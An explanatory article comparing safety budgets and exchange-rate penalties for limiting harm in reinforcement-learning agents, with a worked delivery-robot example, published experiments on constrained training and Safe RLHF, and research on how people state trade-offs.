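# Safety budgets or exchange rates: two ways to tell an AI agent how much harm to accept

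## Two ways to limit harm in a trained agent

Designers who train an AI agent by reward can limit the harm it does with a safety budget or an exchange rate. A safety budget caps the harm, for example at two collisions per thousand hours. An exchange rate sets how much reward the agent loses for each harm, so that one collision might cancel the reward of a hundred deliveries. Researchers disagree about which number a designer should have to specify.

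### Training by reward

In this field, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a heating controller or a chatbot. Reinforcement learning is one way to make an agent better at its task. The computing society ACM (2025), which gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the Turing Award for founding the subject, described it as learning to behave more successfully using reward, a signal to the agent about the quality of its behaviour. Developers used the method to build AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, and for part of ChatGPT's training.

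An agent's policy is the rule that sets what it does in each situation it might meet, or how likely it is to take each possible action. Training starts with a poor policy, lets the agent act, adds up the reward, and then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent's only feedback is the reward, a number that doesn't identify the right action.

Because of chance, the same policy will collect different total rewards on different runs. The agent's goal is therefore to maximise the expected total, the average over very many runs, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal this way. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations (states), the actions open to the agent in each, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and the reward that comes with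 that move.

Anything the reward omits has no effect on training. If a robot earns a point for each delivery and loses nothing when it runs into someone, training will favour speed even if the robot hits people.

### A price or a ceiling

So the designer has to account for harm somehow, and can start by measuring it separately from the reward, as a second number called the cost. The simplest kind is an indicator cost, which is 1 whenever a named event happens and 0 otherwise, so its average is the event's frequency. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used indicator costs in tasks where simulated robots have to reach goals or push boxes without touching vases, pillars or moving obstacles. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used them for video game characters, one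 of which had to keep off forbidden terrain 99% of the time. Collisions, injuries and unsafe answers are natural units, meaning that people already count harm in them.

Given a reward and a cost, the designer can pose either of two problems. R(π) is the expected total reward under a policy π, and C(π) is the expected total cost.

- With an exchange rate *w*: find the policy that maximises R(π) − *w* × C(π).
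- With a safety budget *d*: find the policy that maximises R(π) among those for which C(π) ≤ *d*.

The two methods use the same agent, reward and cost, but differ in the number a human supplies. An exchange rate is an amount of reward per unit of harm (deliveries per collision), while a budget is an amount of harm over some stretch of activity (collisions per thousand hours).

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the benchmark's announcement, illustrates the contrast with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine at the start and doesn't change it. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets that rate.

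The budget problem is formally called a constrained Markov decision process, and it has a history outside AI safety. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits. Twenty years later, Ray and colleagues proposed this formalism as the main one for safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing damage while it learns by trial and error. It is still used. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same maximisation under the same limit *d*.

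The ceiling applies to an average. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026), a study of heating and ventilation in buildings, distinguishes a limit on the average violation over an episode, which single steps may exceed, from a constraint that must hold at every step. A robot with a budget of two collisions per thousand hours can have five in a bad stretch and still be within budget. Ray and colleagues mention stricter limits, such as ceilings on the probability that total cost passes some level or on the average cost of the worst outcomes. Most of the argument, however, is about the plain safety budget, which limits expected cost.

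### A delivery robot

An invented example of a delivery robot with four settings shows the difference. The table below gives each setting's average number of deliveries and collisions in 1,000 hours of work. The last column is the number of deliveries minus 100 for every collision.

| Setting | Deliveries | Collisions | Score at 100 deliveries per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
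| Slow | 1,000 | 1 | 900 |
| Medium | 1,400 | 3 | 1,100 |
| Fast | 1,600 | 8 | 800 |

The robot can also mix settings at random, for instance by tossing a coin every hour, which gives the corresponding average of their deliveries and collisions.

A robot trained only on deliveries learns to use the fast setting, with its eight collisions. If the designer decides that a collision cancels 100 deliveries, the medium setting scores highest, and the robot will have three collisions per 1,000 hours, a figure the designer never specified. Mixing settings cannot raise the score, because a mix only scores the average of its parts. The rate does not have to be exact here, since medium is best anywhere between 40 and 200 deliveries per collision. Above 200, the slow setting is best, and above 1,000, it is best for the robot to stay parked.

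Suppose the designer instead sets a budget of two collisions. Medium and fast each exceed it, while slow is one collision under it. An even mix of slow and medium has exactly two collisions and makes 1,200 deliveries, the most that any policy within the budget can achieve. Running fast for one hour in seven and slow for the rest also results in two collisions, but makes only about 1,086 deliveries. This budget is binding, meaning that a looser one would allow more deliveries. A budget of ten would not bind, since fast has only eight collisions. Plotting the most deliveries attainable at each level of collisions gives the trade-off curve, which in this example joins the four settings with straight lines.

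The coin toss follows from the theory and isn't peculiar to this example. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no chance. Roy and colleagues, following Altman, note that this is no longer guaranteed once a constraint is added. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with only two states. An agent must choose between staying put and making a move that one measure rewards and another penalises, and the best policy within the limit is to move with a certain probability. The post also concedes that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomness where they expect to be able to explain and reproduce what a system did.

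It follows that no exchange rate singles out the even mix of slow and medium. At any rate just below 200 the best policy is medium, and at any rate just above it the best policy is slow. At exactly 200 both score 800, and so does every mixture of the two, including medium on its own, which breaks the budget. The blog post makes the point in general: even someone who knew the perfect penalty weight in advance could maximise the penalised reward and land on the wrong policy, because several policies tie. The two formulations are therefore close relatives without being two notations for one thing. (The 200 is the slope of the trade-off curve at the budget, and critics of budgets make a good deal of it.)

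### How training meets a budget

Training can only push a number upwards, so a budget has to be translated into something training can maximize. The common solution is a penalty whose size changes during training. The training program subtracts an amount λ, the multiplier, from the reward for each unit of cost, usually starting from λ = 0. After each round it compares the measured cost C with the budget *d*, raising λ if the cost is over budget and lowering it if the cost is under. The new value is λ + η(C − *d*), where η is a step size, or zero if that would be negative. Take the robot, with a budget of 2 collisions and a step size of 10, and suppose (unrealistically) that it retrains completely between adjustments. At λ = 0 it runs fast and has eight collisions, six over budget, so λ rises to 60. Medium speed is now best, but it causes three collisions, one over budget, so λ rises by 10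 each round until, at about 200, slow speed becomes best. Slow speed causes only one collision, so λ falls and medium becomes best again. From then on, the robot switches between the two speeds. Averaged over those later rounds, it has two collisions and makes 1,200 deliveries.

### Which number, not which algorithm

A fixed penalty and a moving multiplier can be implemented with almost identical code. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the multiplier method with a step size of zero, so that λ never leaves its starting value. The difference is whether a person chose and held to the penalty or the limit on harm. A designer who retrains the robot with one penalty after another until it has no more than two collisions is adjusting the multiplier by hand to meet a budget, whatever formula the code contains.

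Much of the literature instead compares procedures for training agents, with mixed results. Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, using an algorithm called PPO, with no safety constraint, as the baseline. PPO with a moving multiplier cut the excess over the budget to under 3% of the baseline's, but collected only 24% of its reward. A rival method, Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty at every update, kept 78% of the reward and 59% of the excess, a worse result than they had expected. In the heating study, Chen and colleagues found that the ranking depended on how long they trained. A method that replaced each action with the nearest one predicted to keep rooms comfortable did best early on, but the moving multiplier later overtook it. The agent trained with the fixed penalty never learned to keep the rooms comfortable.

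The hopping of the robot's multiplier, λ, is still a technical problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a small simulation in which the policy swings between extremes forever if λ changes more slowly than the policy, but settles if λ changes faster. According to the post, nearly all the papers that update the two at different speeds have those speeds the wrong way round.

Such results matter to engineers, but they concern how well a program solves a problem that somebody has already posed. Ramirez and colleagues make the same distinction. They argue that a badly chosen step size means solving the right problem poorly, whereas a badly chosen penalty weight means solving the wrong problem, and they call the choice between penalty and constraint conceptual rather than algorithmic. Ray and colleagues likewise say they are not advocating any particular algorithm. An unstable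 training run is therefore no evidence that people cannot state budgets, and an algorithm that exactly meets a budget of two collisions does not show that two was the right number.

The question is which of the two numbers, *w* or *d*, a designer can give reliably, and which others can check. A designer gives a number reliably if they give about the same one when the question is worded differently, and stand by it after seeing the behaviour it leads to. Others can check a number if people outside the design team can establish whether the agent conforms to it. Proponents of budgets hold that people can state ceilings in natural units but cannot state exchange rates. Critics reply that anyone who picks a ceiling also picks an exchange rate, without examining it.

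Setting either number wrong can cause many more collisions or lost deliveries. If a designer would, on reflection, choose an exchange rate of 100 deliveries per collision but writes 30, the result is the fast robot and eight collisions. Writing 300 results in the slow robot, with one collision and 400 fewer deliveries than the medium robot would have made. With a budget, writing 1 instead of the intended 2 loses 200 deliveries, and writing 4 doubles the expected collisions in return for 240 more deliveries.

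## The case for stating budgets

Proponents of budgets start from what designers know. They argue that a designer can usually say how much harm is tolerable, but not what penalty would hold an agent to that amount. The designer should therefore supply the level and leave the penalty to the training program. Pieced together from several papers, the argument has four premises:

1. Designers know the acceptable level of harm in natural units, or a client, regulator or standard gives it to them.
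2. They have no comparable knowledge of the right penalty.
3. Nobody can work out, before training, what behaviour a given penalty will produce.
4. Once someone has stated the level, an algorithm can find the penalty.

Anyone who accepts all four has little reason to ask a designer for a penalty. OpenAI drew that conclusion about its self-driving car: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". But nearly all the experiments concern training, and very few concern what designers know.

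### Levels that designers already have

Ray and colleagues appeal to engineering practice. Safety engineers identify hazards and keep a system's state and behaviour away from them, which already has the form of a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues add that many limits are imposed on the designer from outside. For example, a company can't ship a model built for a phone if it needs more memory than the phone allows, however good it is otherwise. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, says that chatbot operators think in rates and can name a ceiling of a few percent on the harmful requests that a model helps with, and a similar one on the legitimate requests that it turns down.

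The video game company Ubisoft, where Roy and colleagues did their research, has a homelier example. One of its game characters learned to cross a map but kept jumping when it had no need to. How large a penalty should a jump carry? It is hard even to know where to begin, whereas a limit of 10% on jumping is easy to state and leaves the character free to jump when it must. (It helps that a jump is an event one can count. With other kinds of cost, Roy and colleagues concede, thresholds are hard to guess too.)

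Ramirez and colleagues explain why penalties are harder to think about than limits. A penalty weight only sets how much one quantity matters relative to others, which are often in different units. Its effect is usually nonlinear, so doubling it may have no effect or a very large one. A weight that works on one task may also fail on another, while a limit of 10% means the same thing on both.

All this makes it plausible that people find levels easier to state, but it doesn't show that they would stand by the levels they state. The thresholds in published experiments are weaker evidence than they look. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a driving model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. Their benchmark scores a scene at zero for any such failure.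 They relaxed this to 99% because an all-or-nothing score gives a model too little to learn from, not because they thought one collision in a hundred scenes was acceptable. They also trained language models on school maths problems, with a threshold for correct answers to stop the models from becoming less accurate as they shortened their answers. They say outright that they don't consider correctness a requirement only up to a threshold.

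*SB-TRPO* (2025), which also favors constraints, objects that any ceiling above zero is an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. The amount of violation an agent needs in order to learn varies greatly between tasks, so the ceiling becomes another setting to tune. The paper proposes a ceiling of zero instead, which would mean the delivery robot stays parked. Zero is sensible where an agent can do its job without causing any harm, but most of the disagreement about budgets concerns jobs where it can't.

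### Predicting what a penalty will do

Ray and colleagues say that designers have no "invertible map" they could check before training to convert between a safety specification and the correct penalty. A designer cannot put "two collisions" into a formula and get the penalty. This is almost possible for the delivery robot, because the table lists every setting and the penalties at which the robot changes speed can be worked out from it. But a real designer has no such table and must train agents to find those penalties. Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty, even one that eventually produces a safe agent, does not keep harm within limits while the agent is still learning.

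The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this warning, using the example of a 100-point penalty for a collision. The agent may collide anyway because it expects more reward elsewhere, because the designer scaled the penalty wrongly, or because the agent misjudges the consequences of its actions in unfamiliar situations.

Experience with one task is also a poor guide to the next. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, to spare the motors. They tried the same fixed penalties on all six. The table compares no penalty with a penalty of 0.1.

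| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Torque, penalty 0.1 | Reward, no penalty | Reward, penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 32.8% | 94 | 17 |
| Walker | 24.6% | 13.6% | 3,364 | 824 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 15.7% | 2,611 | 866 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 28.5% | 617 | 1,152 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% | 13.9% | 2,990 | −0.4 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 16.6% | 1,313 | 1,012 |

The ant and the half-cheetah came within the 25% limit, but the ant kept about three-quarters of its reward while the half-cheetah lost all of it. The swimmer and the humanoid stayed over the limit. With a penalty a thousand times larger (100), the humanoid used more torque (30.5%) than it had with no penalty.

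Roy and colleagues measured how the difficulty of choosing penalty weights grows with the number of requirements. Their game character had to reach a goal, and they gave each requirement one of seven weights, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale. They trained a separate agent for every combination and tested it over 1,000 episodes. With a single requirement, to look at a marker 90% of the time, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many of those agents also navigated well. They then added the requirement to keep off lava 99% of the time, and only two of the 49 combinations gave an agent that met both requirements and navigated well. When they also required the character to have energy left 99% of the time, none of the 343 combinations worked. At seven weights each, five requirements would take 16,807 training runs.

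Finding a penalty that meets even a single requirement can take several attempts. In a paper first posted in May 2025 and since revised, Ramirez and colleagues report two tests outside reinforcement learning. In one, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, which reduces the computation needed to run it. They trained the network once with too weak a penalty and once with too strong a penalty, then repeatedly tried a value in between. It took seven training runs to get within one percentage point of the target.

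In the other test, a program sorting examples into two classes had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none landed on 70%. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. Those six met the requirement, but overshooting it reduced accuracy. With the penalty that came closest to 70%, the program classified 74% of examples correctly, against 84% for a program held at the target. The jump between neighbouring penalties follows the same staircase pattern as the delivery robot's. Ramirez and colleagues grant in a footnote that a finer sweep might well find a penalty that lands on 70%.

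Developers of language models still choose penalties by trial. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes training a therapy chatbot with a reward for clinical skill and a penalty for safety violations. The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. With no penalty, the violation rate was 43%. The two largest penalties often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training. The researchers settled on 0.1, which gave a rate of 13%. No one had set that rate as a target beforehand.

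Some penalties are much easier to choose. *RLVP* (2026) reports on language-model agents doing system administration and customer service, trained with a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for harmful actions along the way. The penalty brought violations close to zero while task success stayed high, across several model sizes. On a harder set of command-line tasks, which the model rarely solved with or without the penalty, it cut harmful actions about sixfold. An agent can follow the rules in these tasks without giving up any success. If the delivery robot had a fifth setting with 1,600 deliveries and no collisions, any penalty above zero would select it, so the designer wouldn't need an exact number. The same is true of Roy and colleagues' marker, which barely interfered with navigation, whereas the lava lay in the way. So penalties are hard to choose mainly when avoiding harm conflicts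 with the task, which is also when a designer has to decide how much harm to accept.

### Letting training find the penalty

A multiplier that rises and falls with the measured cost is meant to make the search unnecessary. Ramirez and colleagues repeated their 70% test with a multiplier, using the same 20 values as step sizes. Fifteen reached the target, and the other five changed the multiplier too slowly to reach it in the time allowed. The adjustment made each run about 5% slower in this test and under 2% slower in the test with the zeroed parameters, which is far less time than several extra runs would take. The comparison slightly favors the multiplier, because a step size only has to get it to the right penalty eventually, while a fixed penalty has to be right from the start. But proponents see this as the method's advantage, since a designer who doesn't know the right penalty can be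 badly wrong about the step size and still meet the limit.

Results with agents are more mixed. The multiplier brought torque under 25% for three of Tessler and colleagues' six robots and left the others at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. Roy and colleagues found that it handled each of five requirements separately. When they imposed all five at once, the agent obeyed the rules but never learned to reach its goal. They solved this by adding a requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and by letting the multiplier for that requirement also strengthen the main reward. Those agents trained for 10 million steps and the agents in the penalty grids for 3 million, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

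Girgis and colleagues compared the methods more directly, on difficult driving scenes that the model had not trained on. Models trained with two sets of hand-chosen weights, one equal and one based on the starting model's weaknesses, scored at most 0.62 overall, below the starting model's 0.65. The model trained on stated rates scored 0.77 but fell short of those rates. It avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7% of scenes and stayed on the drivable area in 92.8%, against a target of 99% for both. In synthetic scenes that tested its ability to correct course, the figures were 85.3% and 83.0%. The team tried only two sets of weights, so a longer search might have found better ones.

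For chatbots, the best-known method of this kind is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to score answers as those people would. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, Safe RLHF learns one score for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, then maximises average helpfulness while a multiplier keeps average harmfulness under a set threshold. Several groups have built on it:

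- Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, object that treating safety as something to trade against helpfulness can lead to unacceptable answers in sensitive domains. They require the limit to hold with high statistical confidence, and tested their method on three small language models.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while it is writing an answer.
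- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* itself returns to a fixed penalty as the means of enforcing the constraint.

These methods still use a budget, but with less of its appeal. They limit a harmfulness score learned from people's comparisons rather than the number of unsafe answers, and a ceiling on that score is about as hard to interpret as a penalty weight.

Han states the budgets in natural units, allowing at most 10% harmful help and at most 10% refusals of harmless requests. Han trained a model that reads images and text, using a separate program, the scorer, to estimate the probability that each answer was harmful or a refusal, but the obvious way of doing this failed twice.

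The scorer's averages caused the problem. The scorer was good at telling which of two answers was worse, but it put the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18% when the true rate was 2%. A multiplier stops changing when the measured rate equals the budget, so training pushes the true rate toward the budget minus the scorer's error. Here the budget was 10% and the error was 16 percentage points, which made the target −6%. No model can refuse a negative share of requests, so the refusal multiplier kept rising, and the pressure against refusing became so strong that the harm budget had little effect.

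The training method caused the other failure. GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, an answer with probability *p* of being harmful gets a reward of 1 − *p*, and the penalty subtracts another λ*p*, where λ is the penalty's multiplier. The total is 1 − (1 + λ)*p*, so the differences between answers and the standard deviation are both multiplied by 1 + λ. The division cancels this factor, so raising λ doesn't change what the model learns, however high it goes. Girgis and colleagues had found a related distortion when several costs share one standard deviation, and fixed it by standardising each cost separately before weighting it.

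Han adopted that fix and corrected the scorer's averages using a few hundred labelled answers. Harmful help on about a thousand test prompts fell to 4.8%, from 8.9% with no budget. With the fix to GRPO but an uncorrected scorer, it was 7.6%. A stated budget of 10% limits harmful help to 10% by the scorer's count, which can differ from the true rate. So an algorithm can find the penalty, but only if the training method lets the penalty take effect and the measured rate is close to the true one.

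### Two kinds of ignorance

The claim that designers don't know the right penalty can mean either that they don't know what behaviour a given penalty will produce or that they don't know what a harm is worth. The experiments are good evidence for the first claim but no evidence about the second.

Suppose a designer is sure that a collision is as bad as losing 100 deliveries, perhaps after adding up repairs and compensation, but has no idea how the robot will behave under that penalty. The designer trains the robot once, with a penalty of 100, and gets medium speed and three collisions. The number of collisions may be a surprise, but it isn't a mistake. Medium speed adds two collisions to slow speed's one, and gains 200 deliveries for each, twice as many as the designer thinks are needed to make up for a collision. The designer therefore doesn't need to search for a different penalty.

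A designer could have the full table of settings, and so know what the robot will do at every penalty from zero to 1,000, but still not know whether avoiding a collision is worth giving up 50 deliveries or 500. The designer can't settle this with more training runs, because the table already covers every penalty.

A search over penalties makes sense only for someone who already has a target. Roy and colleagues counted an agent as a success if it looked at the marker 90% of the time and kept off lava 99% of the time, and Ramirez and colleagues looked for penalties that would produce 50% zeros or an average of 70%. Both groups chose these levels first, then tested whether a penalty could reach them. Their results show that fixed penalties are a clumsy way to meet a budget, but not whether anyone should have started with a budget. A designer who already had an exchange rate between reward and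 harm in mind would have set the penalty at that rate, and would have had no reason to call the resulting agent a failure for missing 99%.

Developers who don't know what a penalty will do can find out with more computing. With one requirement, trying values between a penalty that is too weak and one that is too strong usually gets close within a few runs. With several requirements, testing every combination soon takes too many runs, but a multiplier can do the search in a single run. In one of Han's budget runs, the harm multiplier peaked at about 2, a weight Han calls "an output of the constrained run". When Han trained a new model with the penalty fixed at 2, the rate of harmful help was 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the budget run's 7.6%.

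That weight is a poor measure of how bad a harmful answer is. The multiplier in the same run later settled at 1.42, and a penalty fixed at 1.42 worked no better than having no budget. With a different scorer, a penalty of 2 left harmful help at 9.7%, while a budget with corrected averages brought it to 7.1%. So the weight that works depends on the scorer and the course of training, neither of which changes how bad a harmful answer is. The therapy chatbot's developers likewise rejected the higher penalties because they made training unstable, and a penalty chosen for that reason does not estimate how much a violation harms a patient.

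Budgets can still help when a designer knows exactly how bad a harm is, because that knowledge does not always give them a usable penalty. Roy and colleagues' character earned small rewards for moving towards the goal and a larger one for arriving, so someone who knew exactly how bad it was to step in lava would still have had to convert that into these points. The conversion is simple when the reward counts deliveries or money, but many rewards include terms that are there only to help the agent learn. Training may also fail to find the best policy for a given penalty, as the humanoid's response to a very large penalty suggests. Unlike a fixed penalty, even a correct one, a multiplier changes with the measured harm, so it can make up for some of these failures.

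The four-premise argument therefore has a modest conclusion and an ambitious one. The modest conclusion is that designers who have a level of harm in mind should state it and let training find the penalty, which the experiments support fairly well. The ambitious conclusion is that designers should think in levels because they cannot say what harms are worth. Supporting that would require evidence about people, which training runs cannot provide.

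### Preferences without a threshold

Proponents do not want a budget for everything. Ramirez and colleagues say that penalties may suit soft preferences, and also stand-in measures for which no clear threshold exists. A hard limit in such cases may draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem warrants. They advise designers to decide first whether a quantity is a preference or a non-negotiable requirement, and to use a constraint only for a requirement. (They also worry that a penalty lets a developer relax a requirement without anyone noticing.)

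In the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) goes further and recommends constraints as the default, having found them much more intuitive than weights. Roy admits that constraints lengthen training and that some kinds of behaviour can't be reduced to an event that either happens or doesn't, but thinks the time saved on redesigning rewards makes up for this. Roy also contrasts rules that allow some tolerance, such as being on time, with rules that don't, such as not killing.

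A budget of two collisions per thousand hours fits neither description well, because it is a firm limit that still permits some harm. Ray and colleagues defend such limits by saying that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured quantity no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. That is plausible for motor torque, where wear may stop mattering below some level, but much less plausible for collisions, where fewer is always better. If every collision matters, the second is acceptable only because avoiding it would mean losing too many deliveries, so a designer who accepts it has already weighed collisions against deliveries, however roughly.

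## Whether designers can say what a harm is worth

A designer who has weighed collisions against deliveries may still be unable to state the exchange rate between them as a number. Proponents of budgets rely on this when they argue that designers think in levels of harm rather than exchange rates. The evidence comes from the penalties designers have written into rewards and from research on how people answer when asked for a trade-off.

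### Prices in published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reward, which were all they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. In one of the ten, the simulated cars could not collide, which left nine rewards to test.

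The test compares three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway there, and in the last it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. But when Knox and colleagues estimated the total reward for each drive, seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. The table shows five of the nine.

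| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving in a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The roundabout reward shows how this happens. The car earns up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and loses 10 points for a collision, so the penalty cancels two-tenths of a second of good driving. A crash also ends the trip and forfeits the remaining points, but by then the car has already earned about 600. (One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world standards.)

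The intersection and crowd rewards put the three drives in the right order, so they need a finer test. How likely must success be before driving scores as well as staying parked? Take an invented reward of −100 for a crash, 0 for staying parked and 10 for a completed trip. If *p* is the probability of success, the two options score the same when

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives *p* = 100/110, or about 91%. This is the indifference point. Above it the reward favours driving, and below it the reward favours staying parked.

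Knox and colleagues convert 91% into kilometres per collision because it is hard to tell whether the percentage is strict or lax. At 91%, the car completes ten trips for every crash. If a trip is one kilometre long and the crash comes halfway, the car covers 10.5 km per collision. In general, if *p* is the share of trips completed, the distance is (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) times the length of a trip. A designer who wanted the invented reward to require 100,000 km per collision would have to change the value of a crash from −100 to about −1,000,000.

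For the intersection reward, the indifference point is 83%, and trips are about 20 metres long, which works out at one collision every 0.11 km. For the crowd reward it is 96%. That sounds demanding, but the trips are only 40 metres long, so the reward favours driving even if the car hits something every 1.02 km. (The paper's appendix prints −515.71 as the total for this crash. Its own formula gives about −2,342, the figure in the table, and that is the one that leads to 1.02 km.)

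Knox and colleagues compared these distances with how far American drivers travel per police-reported crash. They used the age group with the highest figure, drivers aged 50 to 60, and the one with the lowest, drivers aged 16 and 17. They also roughly estimated the risk for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying that group's risk by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score higher by driving than by not driving.

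A car trained on that reward would not necessarily drive so badly, because the indifference point only marks the worst driving that the reward still ranks above parking. The distances also depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths. Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall result, and a 2,000-fold gap leaves plenty of room for error.

Researchers on eight of the papers described how they designed the reward, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. They had a practical reason to keep the collision penalty low, since a car penalized heavily for every crash may learn to stay still before it learns to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the true penalty separately, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it as the car improves. The penalties in these papers were set to make training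 work. They are very poor estimates of what a collision is worth, but apparently nobody had asked the designers for such an estimate.

Later work has changed little. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes collision penalties that designers still set by hand, and finds no safety standard that defines safety in a way a reward could use. Some designers at least make the penalty grow with the car's speed at impact, so that worse crashes are penalised more. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an earlier reward that subtracts 200 points for a crash and, at every step, adds points equal to the car's speed in metres per second. About 25 steps at the desired 8 metres per second make up for a crash. The paper's own version subtracts another 200 points at any step where the car comes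 too close to hitting the vehicle ahead, so a near miss carries the same penalty as a collision.

Another approach is to ask people for comparisons instead of numbers. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it hard to score drives consistently but sometimes easy to say which of two drives is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's rankings match a person's, and warns that it can mislead designers if the person's stated preferences are inaccurate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a faulty reward using comparisons between pairs of runs, but a computer generated those comparisons from a reward already known to be right. Such an experiment can show that a method makes good use of accurate comparisons, but not whether people give accurate ones, which psychologists and economists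 have studied for decades.

### Asking people for a price

Elicitation means asking people questions or offering them choices to get the numbers a decision method needs. Much of the research on it seems at first to support proponents of safety budgets.

William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked people how much their households would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 among people told that 2,000 birds were at stake, $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. That is 4 cents a bird in the smallest case and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest, so the survey gives no usable price per bird. Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggest that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put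 a dollar figure on how they feel about it.

The bird survey has a flaw, though. Michael Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation*, pointed out that the questionnaire also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the bird population. People who went by these percentages had little reason to give very different answers.

Even careful surveys about risks to human life run into a similar problem. Someone who would pay $1,000 to lower their yearly risk of death by one in 10,000 should be willing to pay about $5,000 to lower it by five in 10,000, as long as the sum is small relative to their income. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) states this rule and reports that survey answers have not consistently fit it, despite researchers' efforts to explain the probabilities.

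A different mistake comes from asking how important something is, because the answer has no definite meaning until someone says which differences in harm and reward it compares. Suppose the delivery robot's designer says that safety is twice as important as deliveries. Across the robot's four settings, collisions range from 0 to 8 and deliveries from 0 to 1,600. If avoiding all eight collisions matters twice as much as gaining all 1,600 deliveries, each collision is worth 400 deliveries, and the robot should run slowly. But the designer may have been thinking only about medium and fast speeds, which differ by five collisions and 200 deliveries. In that case each collision is worth 80 deliveries, and medium speed is best.

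People should change their weights when the range of outcomes changes, but Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) that people adjust them too little. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Gregory Fischer found that people's weights responded more to the range when the question made it explicit, and responded best when people had to trade one specific outcome against another.

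Some people refuse to put a price on a harm. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people say they would not trade for anything, especially money. People who hold such a value tend to treat the amount of harm as irrelevant, so they consider destroying a small part of a forest as wrong as destroying a large part. Taken literally, a protected value against collisions sets an infinite exchange rate, so the robot has to stay parked.

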